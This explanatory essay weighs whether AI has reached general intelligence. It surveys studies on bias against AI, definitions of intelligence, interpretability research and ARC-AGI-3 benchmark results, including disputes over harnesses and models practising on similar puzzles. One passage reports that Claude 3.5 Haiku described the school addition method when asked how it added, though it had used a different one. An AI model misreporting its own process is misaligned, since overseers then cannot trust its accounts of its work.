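Agüera y Arcas and Manyika say that people have more recently, and quietly, switched from comparing AI with individual people to comparing it with humanity as a whole. This change is harder to defend. They cite Humanity's Last Exam, for which nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields wrote questions. One question requires translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. In 2025, when the best models scored between 3.3% and 18.8%, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspected that the median human score would be close to zero.

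The exam is a fair way to measure progress in models that have outgrown easier tests, but it would be evasive to cite a low score as proof that a model lacks general intelligence. Nobody has shown that an ordinary person's range of abilities was a poor standard for general intelligence, and nobody applies the exam's standard to people. For example, we don't take a nurse's inability to read Palmyrene as evidence that she lacks general intelligence.

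Agüera y Arcas and Manyika believe that an AI researcher from 2002, shown the LLMs of 2025, would have said without hesitation that AGI had arrived. Nobody can check this, and they also give an innocent explanation for why the standard for AGI keeps changing: no single advance seems decisive. Some sceptics have kept the old standard, such as a critic who says that a model is still less reliable than an ordinary office worker at ordinary office work. Better results at that work could prove her wrong.

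## Whether sceptics are motivated by a wish to stay special

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also accused some sceptics of rejecting the evidence because they want humans to stay special. To confirm this about a particular sceptic, we would need to know that she has this wish and would judge machines more favourably without it. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence that people judge AI and humans differently, but much less evidence about why they do.

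### What people consider essential to being human

Stanford researchers Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the question when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing these victories often seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI could not yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

Researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour. In a survey, 200 people rated humans above AI on all 20, but only slightly above it on the shared ones.

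About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. *The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports this result and further experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in total. Just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. With about 400 people in each group, an experiment can usually detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, so the result could be reliable even if people's ideas of humanity changed only slightly.

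The two researchers had also predicted that people would rate shared attributes, such as logic, as less essential to being human after reading about AI, but they did not. This counts against the idea that people disown an ability as soon as a machine acquires it. The question was also about what makes us human, and a person can decide that love is central to being human while still thinking that a machine is intelligent.

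People might also have given these answers without feeling threatened. Someone who has just read about motorbikes will probably mention pedals when asked what is essential to a bicycle, even if they don't feel protective of bicycles.

Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made LLMs famous. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) describes a later experiment in which people rated their own capacity to act and to feel, and how far these capacities are unique to humans, before and after seeing an LLM's responses. Afterwards, people rated their own capacities more highly but considered them less uniquely human. This is compatible with the earlier result, because something can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as breathing is. But we would not expect the later result if people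 generally defended human uniqueness when they felt it was under threat.

*AI-induced dehumanization* found that when people saw a machine with social and emotional skills as having a humanlike mind, they came to see actual people as less human. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities that no human has, which led people to contrast humans with machines.

### Work labelled as made by AI

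Studies of art bear more directly on the charge because some of them measure belief in human exceptionalism, at least about creativity. In four experiments with 1,708 people, *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people liked the same artwork less, thought it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. The effect was stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues concluded that people seem to mark down AI art to protect a shaken belief in human uniqueness. UBC News presented this suggestion as fact in its headline, *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023).

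But anyone who believes that only humans can be creative will rate a machine's painting as less creative, whether or not they care about human status. The experiments did not establish why people hold that belief. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* makes a similar criticism, and adds that all the participants came from two Western countries. A better test of motive would be to make some participants feel more secure about humanity's place in the world and see whether they rated AI art more highly.

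It can also be reasonable to care how someone made a picture. If you learn that an artist traced a drawing from a photograph, you will think less of her skill, even though the drawing looks the same.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran a much larger set of experiments on creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 of them, with 27,491 participants, who rated writing lower if they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. According to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, the average drop was 6.2%, enough to lower a score of 70 out of 100 to about 66. An early version of this research, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had found no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories.

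Raj and his colleagues found that the drop in how much people valued writing labelled as AI-generated depended on how authentic the writing seemed. A reader may want a poem about grief to come from somebody who has grieved, which is different from wanting humans to be superior. Raj also pointed out, in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the study didn't measure how good AI writing is, because the text was the same under both labels.

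The label matters outside art too. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI had this advantage only when it was labelled as human.

One experiment suggests that people could be biased towards work they believe is human without feeling threatened by AI. Researchers gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, along with versions written by GPT-4, and sometimes swapped the labels. People favoured work labelled as human by about 14 percentage points, while the AI models favoured it by about 34. The models have no human status to protect, and they presumably learned the bias from human writing and human ratings. People could likewise pick it up from what others say about AI.

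### Judgements of how well a machine reasons

People can have a low opinion of AI paintings and still believe that machines are intelligent. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, came closer to testing that belief by asking students to judge reasoning. They gave 129 students at a Chinese university two passages on why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills, both from drafts of the same student's paper. Baidu's chatbot had written one, and the student had written the other. Nobody told the participants which was which, but at least 90% guessed correctly.

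About 54% of the students rated the human passage higher for its logical argument, 25% preferred the AI passage and 20% rated them equally. Students who preferred the human passage tended to overlook the AI passage's clear structure, and they mistook the human passage's fluency for logic. Those who preferred the AI passage failed to notice that the chatbot had invented its evidence.

In a second study, with 233 student volunteers, Cun and colleagues reported that opinions of AI's logical ability predicted how people rated the two passages. They attribute this to anthropocentrism, but they did not measure whether anyone wanted humans to stay special. The passages also differed in quality, so some of the students may have preferred the better one. As labelled, the published averages show that students who preferred the AI passage had a slightly lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 on a six-point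 scale) than students who preferred the human one (3.76). Either someone swapped the labels or the finding is the reverse of what the paper claims. It would be unwise to rely on this study until somebody repeats it, preferably with the same passage under different labels.

*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) measured belief in human uniqueness and found that people who hold it more strongly are less willing to use generative AI. It interprets this as a motivated effort to preserve human superiority. But it found that emotional reactions to dealing with AI mattered more than belief in uniqueness. A person can also refuse to work with a system she considers very intelligent, perhaps because she fears for her job.

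Ordinary people may doubt machine minds for other reasons. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) lists several reasons for doubting that an AI is sentient. People find it hard to imagine dealing with a very humanlike AI, they hesitate to believe something that nobody around them seems to believe, and some think that a mind needs a biological substrate. The first two reasons don't involve pride, and they could just as easily make someone doubt that a machine is intelligent.

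The people in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public. Even if wounded pride explained all their answers, we would not know why Feser or Maudlin doubts that machines are intelligent. Trained philosophers might be as prone to wounded pride as anyone else, or more so, as Turing suspected of intellectuals when he described the "heads in the sand" objection, but nobody has shown this by experiment.

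### People who credit machines with too much

People also make the opposite mistake of seeing intelligence or feeling in a computer's behaviour when there is little or none. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, after the chatbot ELIZA, whose creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

Turing knew before ELIZA existed that people tend to see minds in machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his remark that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". He also wrote that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Experts therefore have a reason to be less impressed than other people that is unrelated to wanting to be special, though it is not always a good reason.

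Surveys about consciousness are the best-known modern evidence of over-attribution. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that two thirds of a representative sample of Americans gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having conscious experiences. People who used such tools more often were more likely to think this possible, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

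*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), a follow-up with 410 American adults, put the figure at 57%. Both figures make people seem more credulous than they are. Participants used a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. The 57% includes everyone who chose 2 or more, but the median answer was 6.

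The same people gave ChatGPT an average score of 59 out of 100 for intelligence, which covered capacities such as reasoning, planning and memory, but 12 for experience, which covered capacities such as happiness and fear. So these Americans distinguished intelligence from experience, and most of them were not human exceptionalists about intelligence.

Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then gave them advice and told them it came from ChatGPT. The advice came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When the advice disagreed with them, people switched 58% of the time, and those who thought ChatGPT more intelligent switched more. Their accuracy hardly changed. The experiment shows how much people will accept because they think it comes from ChatGPT, though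 trusting ChatGPT about populations is sensible enough.

Other surveys give a very different impression. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems. They considered ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They rated AI systems above inanimate objects but below ants for agency, which included planning and acting. That is surprisingly low for systems that can plan a holiday or write a working program. People may answer differently when they compare a chatbot with ants and chimpanzees than when they rate it alone. Presentation also matters. *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions* found that people credited LLMs with more mental capacities after watching short videos that presented them as companions.

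What persuades people is not always good evidence. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's emotional tone and comments about its own thinking did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. People judge intelligence in a similar way. *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of research on how people respond to AI, says that users take fluent writing as a sign of understanding even when the system does badly on unfamiliar tasks.

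Technical training does not always stop people from attributing sentience to machines too readily. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and itself. Google and most scientists rejected the claim.

Researchers also write about LLMs in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if this was true of at least one sentence. The proportion of anthropomorphic abstracts among those that mentioned LLMs rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

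This is better evidence of how researchers write than of what they believe. A biologist can say that a gene "wants" to spread without believing that it has desires. Ibrahim and Cheng accept that human comparisons have often been useful, but they worry that the habit limits research, for example by encouraging people to measure models with tests designed for humans.

### Who gains from declaring AGI

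Some people have a financial reason to say that AGI has arrived. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train LLMs, and OpenAI sells access to the models, so Huang and Brockman both benefit if customers and investors believe them. Agüera y Arcas's employer, Google, also had a chatbot to promote in 2023.

Companies have also had a financial stake in whether a system is called AGI. OpenAI used to say that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Under those terms, OpenAI could have gained from declaring that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft from disputing it.

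Commercial interests can also raise the standard. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders often judge AI by its profitability, and therefore demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person. A company that buys AI to replace its accountants has good reason to want perfect reliability, but a product can be intelligent without being reliable enough to be worth buying.

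Sceptics also have a personal stake in the debate. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising LLMs, and he will lose his bet with Brundage if AI improves fast enough. A philosopher who has defended the importance of the living body for 30 years would be embarrassed to be wrong, though Froese's change of mind shows such people can still respond to evidence.

### When a motive matters

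Rejecting any of these people's conclusions just because they have something to gain would be an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim as true or false because of where it came from. Suppose an umbrella seller tells you that it will rain tomorrow. He would like you to believe it, but this has no effect on the weather. If he shows you a satellite picture of an approaching storm, you can judge the picture and ignore his motives.

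If a man tells you it is raining but has no picture to show you, his motive is relevant, because his word is your only evidence. He might well have said the same thing on a dry day, so his claim tells you little, though it doesn't make rain less likely than it was before he spoke.

Brockman and Huang named no standard when they said that AGI had arrived. They were mostly asking people to take their word for it, so it was reasonable for Marcus to ask about Huang's financial incentive. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, published their definition and evidence, and Maudlin's argument about the look-up table is equally open to inspection. Whether that argument succeeds depends on its claims about behaviour and intelligence, and a wish for humans to stay special, if Maudlin had one, would not make it weaker.

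This is why the accusation of bias irritated some philosophers. One commenter on Daily Nous was put off by Chen and colleagues' remark that their conclusion is straightforward once people avoid anthropocentric bias. The commenter wrote that a compelling enough argument would stand on its own, without insinuations about those who disagree. That is a little harsh, since Chen and colleagues also give other arguments. But the charge of bias adds nothing unless they can point to a standard that a critic applies to machines and not to people.

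A suspected motive is a good reason to check whether someone applies a double standard to the evidence. People with a stake in an answer tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, often without noticing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes two opposite errors that such people might make. Some take fluent and varied performance as proof of a humanlike mind, while others take next-word prediction and the lack of a body as proof that a model understands nothing.

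Monin told Simmons that people dismiss each advance in AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching", although humans also learn by imitation. We should ask a sceptic who dismisses a model's olympiad medal for this reason about a student who won hers after working through thousands of old problems. The sceptic may have a good answer, perhaps that the student can also explain her method to a beginner and notice when it does not apply. The sceptic could then judge the model by the same standard.

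The same check works on people who say AGI has arrived. Someone impressed by a chatbot's sympathetic conversation should explain why ELIZA's was not equally good evidence for the people who confided in it. One could ask Brockman whether he would have welcomed everyone to the AGI era if an OpenAI competitor had released Astra.

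## What would count as evidence of general intelligence

Sceptics and believers can check each other for double standards only if they agree on a standard for general intelligence. Researchers have proposed several definitions that do not depend on what a system is made of, so anyone can apply them to a person, an octopus or a machine.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Seth and Marcus both borrow Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns this definition into a formula. It describes an agent that acts on an environment, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward for doing well. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head,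 but if they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change her guess.

They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- μ is a single environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in μ.
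- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that μ gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 3 bits with a weight of 1/8 and a more complex one of 5 bits with a weight of 1/32. An all-rounder with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple one and 0.4 in the complex one would score 0.1 + 0.0125, or about 0.11. A specialist with an expected reward of 0 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score only about 0.03. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue would score lower than a very basic program that only records which actions have led to reward.

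Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. With this weighting, agents score higher if they expect the world to be simple until they learn otherwise.

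Nobody can compute this score exactly. To be sure of K(μ), you would have to know that no shorter program describes the environment, which means finding out what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this "halting problem" as the reason and suggests favouring environments that are quick to compute over those with the shortest descriptions. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter therefore call their formula a definition, not a test, though testers could approximate it with a large sample of environments, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to do.

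The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to make little difference, but in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language could give almost any agent a very low score. So even this definition requires deciding which environments matter most.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not guarantee humans a high score. They say it is hard to know how well people would do, because the human brain specialises in information from human senses. They also do not care how an agent works. They reply to Block that an agent may use a gigantic look-up table, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. They reply to Searle that if understanding affects performance, their formula already measures it, and if it does not, it makes no practical difference. This position is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who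 has reasons beyond usefulness for asking whether the machine understands.

### Chollet on skill and efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself, and that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or training it on unlimited data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and experience to learn new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account how much those tasks differ from what it has encountered before. If two players start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition.

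Legg and Hutter had already rejected some definitions that mention efficiency. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it *more* intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. But they were objecting to counting computing resources, and they say that their own formula does reward agents for learning quickly from past data. The distinction between data and computing resources also helps in assessing the complaint on Leiter Reports that LLMs need far more data, memory and energy than people. Chollet's definition gives great weight to the amount of training data and none to energy use.

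The underlying disagreement is about how general human intelligence is. Chollet writes that an "anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary". He compares the mind with the body, which can climb Everest and swim across a lake, though our ancestors evolved to do neither, but cannot survive on Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. He concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that we can only measure intelligence over a range of tasks we understand.

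Chollet's use of humans as a yardstick is not human exceptionalism, because he sees no reason why human efficiency should be an upper limit and thinks people have been bad at recognising intelligence in octopuses and other creatures that do not behave like us. He also gives a reason for using the human standard, so it is not anthropocentric bias in the sense that Chen and colleagues' critics were arguing about. However, a test built on his definition could miss the abilities of a system whose strengths lie outside human tasks.

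*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that our broad everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it. That seems right. An old judge who learns new things slowly but draws on 40 years of experience to decide hard cases well is surely showing intelligence too.

### The ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate in people. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

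| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
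| Total | 27 | 57 |

Marcus is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, which is some evidence that a prominent sceptic and people more hopeful about AI can agree on a standard. Their standard is what one educated person can do, not what humanity as a whole can do. They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. Mitchell would object to this because she doubts that we can separate cognitive from physical intelligence.

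*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up points across the ten abilities, because strength in one can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90 out of 100. It would not qualify as AGI under the definition, which requires 100, but the objection applies to any claim that it is "90% of the way" to AGI.

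But requiring every ability may be too strict. In 1953 surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could hardly form any new long-term memories for the rest of his life. He would have scored close to zero on memory storage, but his IQ remained above average and nobody doubted that he was intelligent. He had learned normally until he was 27, so his case does not show that an LLM is intelligent, but it does show that a zero in that row of the table does not by itself rule out intelligence.

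Using human tests on machines is also risky. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special tricks for answering IQ questions. This assumption holds for people, and even for apes, but might not hold for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly protect against this problem by specifying kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so that testers can keep writing new questions.

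*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares these approaches and finds that definitions based on performance can be loose enough that existing systems already pass, while tests in Chollet's tradition can be so narrow that they measure skill at one type of puzzle. It also notes that a system can outperform an educated adult at tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still do very badly at new kinds of reasoning.

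### What psychologists learned from animals

Even with a definition of general intelligence, a tester can interpret results too generously or too strictly. Psychologists who study animals have worried about both mistakes for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one will explain it.

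Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony learn to do this, and trial and error was enough to explain it. Tony first lifted the latch by accident, when he put his head under it while looking out between the railings, and it took him weeks to do it reliably. A visitor who saw only the finished trick would have thought the dog understood how the latch worked.

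The same caution applies when an LLM solves a famous riddle, since it may have memorised the answer. A tester can check by changing the riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. But Morgan's canon only helps if there is a simpler explanation that works. "It just predicts the next word" describes what engineers first trained the model to do, but not the process inside the model that produces the prediction. Morgan later added that his canon does not rule out higher abilities in an animal if there is independent evidence that it has them.

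In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of how well humans think. Many people accept the following invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible: all roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2024 that LLMs tend to make this kind of mistake too. A critic who takes it as proof that LLMs cannot reason would have to say the same about many university students. A fair critic should compare LLMs' answers with those people actually give, not with those in a logic textbook.

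In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply these lessons to LLMs. They rely on the distinction between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. Researchers readily consider both possibilities with people, but with LLMs they almost always consider only the first. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, crediting a non-human system with human traits without sufficient evidence.

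One bias in judging models, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though "man" and "cabinets" come between them. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no information about the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

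This reasoning is open to abuse, because a defender of AI can always invent a side factor to excuse a failure. Lampinen's study is convincing because the failure went away when he removed the obstacle. A dispute over letter puzzles is harder to settle. Lewis and Mitchell found that LLMs got worse at puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which LLMs were bad at, and that counting is separate from reasoning by analogy. Whether counting is a side issue depends on which ability the tester meant to measure.

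The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that had learned a general method of addition would be competent at it even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that had memorised a giant table of sums would not, because it could not handle sums missing from the table.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

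Researchers can now check some cases like this directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced part of the network with components that were easier to interpret and traced how these components influenced each other. To check the results, they switched components on or off in the original model and looked at how its answers changed.

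The model works along two routes at once. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other uses only the last digits to compute that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method children learn at school (add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens), but the model had used a different method.

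The study does not show that the model cannot add. To add two two-digit numbers, the model needs at most 100 facts about pairs of last digits, which children also memorize, and a rough estimate of the answer. It does not store answers to all 8,100 possible sums. The component for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active when the model had to work out a date from a journal's volume number, although the text contained no plus sign. So the model has a method it can use in different settings, and dismissing that method because it is unlike ours would be mechanistic chauvinism.

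But the method is less general than the one we teach in schools, which works for numbers of any length. The estimate has to be within about five of the right answer, or the model will pick the wrong number with the right last digit. For two ten-digit numbers, an estimate that close would be nearly as hard to find as the answer itself. An LLM can get around the problem by writing out the school method step by step, much as a person would on paper. The evidence therefore supports the view that the model, like most people, has a real but limited ability to do mental arithmetic.

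The model's false account of its method is a reason not to trust what an LLM says about how it thinks. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and it learned to do mental addition separately, during training. This is a shortcoming if intelligence includes knowing one's own reasons, as Jefferson thought when he demanded that a machine know it had written its sonnet. But people also give false accounts of their reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position had influenced them.

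Looking inside a network can also separate two hypotheses that predict the same answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network to do addition in which the numbers start again from zero after reaching a maximum, as on a clock face. The network first memorised the sums it had seen. It then developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers interfered with it, so the network still did poorly on new sums. A tester who looked only at its scores during that period would have concluded that it had only memorised answers. This is the sort of evidence that Maudlin and Block ask for, and its likelihood ratio can strongly favour one hypothesis where another exam result would hardly favour either.

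The technique still has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model they studied was much smaller and simpler than those of 2026. Explaining how a model adds two numbers also falls far short of explaining how it helps to prove a theorem.

### Unfamiliar games

Chollet's definition implies that the best behavioural test would give a system something it has never seen and measure how quickly it learns. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet and the rest of the ARC Prize team released in March 2026, applies this idea using 135 small video games. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes a program for playing them, 25 are public, 55 are for tests that the organisers run, and 55 are for a competition.

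*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the test, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a handful of controls. Nobody explains the rules, what the controls do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that teaches the basics, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught.

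The designers tried to keep knowledge from helping players. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". They assume only what developmental psychologists think all people share from an early age, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Each game also has to differ from the others and from existing video games. To check that nobody could win the non-tutorial levels by luck, the designers had a program play them by pressing buttons at random up to a million times.

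A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the scoring divides the person's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a machine needs 20, the machine gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. A machine that tries everything until something works therefore gets a low score.

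ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. At least one person solved each game, but not everyone solved them all. When the test came out, The Decoder reported that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among the players who completed a level. The median is easier for machines to match, and it is better suited to testing whether a machine learns as well as an ordinary person.

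The best models scored below 1% on the test in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one version and 99.9% on another.

### Why Astra has two scores

The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that they fit. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", far better than it did at maximum effort without the adapter.

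OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under the official conditions but 38.3% with similar features turned on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but a harness built for the benchmark would be unfair. The distinction matters because researchers had already found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which somebody had written a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game, so most of the intelligence behind the higher score came from the person who wrote the harness.

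The Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so the model has to rely on its notes. The people who set the human baseline did not have this handicap. Forgetting therefore looks like one of Millière and Rathkopf's side factors, and the adapter score is the better comparison with people. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with notes alone, and choosing what to write down does take intelligence. But if a person failed the games under these conditions, we would attribute the failure to her memory, not to an inability to learn.

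The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models played under different conditions. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra's shorthand notes, which recorded planned moves as well as rules, are also informative. An LLM's account of its reasoning may be false, as the addition study showed, but these notes were all that Astra could carry forward under the Standard harness, and it could not have used them to plan if they had been nonsense.

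### What the games leave out

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This doesn't necessarily mean that it learns faster than people, because the score counts only moves, and a model can reason for any length of time between them. ARC Prize paid its human players for each session plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish games quickly but no obvious reason to save moves. People might also use fewer moves if they were told to save them and given much more time.

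It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. The ARC-AGI-3 paper says that models probably learned the style of the two earlier ARC tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right colour code for ARC puzzles although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. A company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and practise on them. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, The Decoder raises this worry about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public and which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

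Those results are about a different model, and practising on one kind of game is not cheating, since people who have played many video games also pick up new ones faster. But Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to it. Testing Astra on games whose format nobody has published would settle the question.

ARC Prize said before any model did well that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard when it refused to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and small games with fixed rules cover only a few of those skills. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

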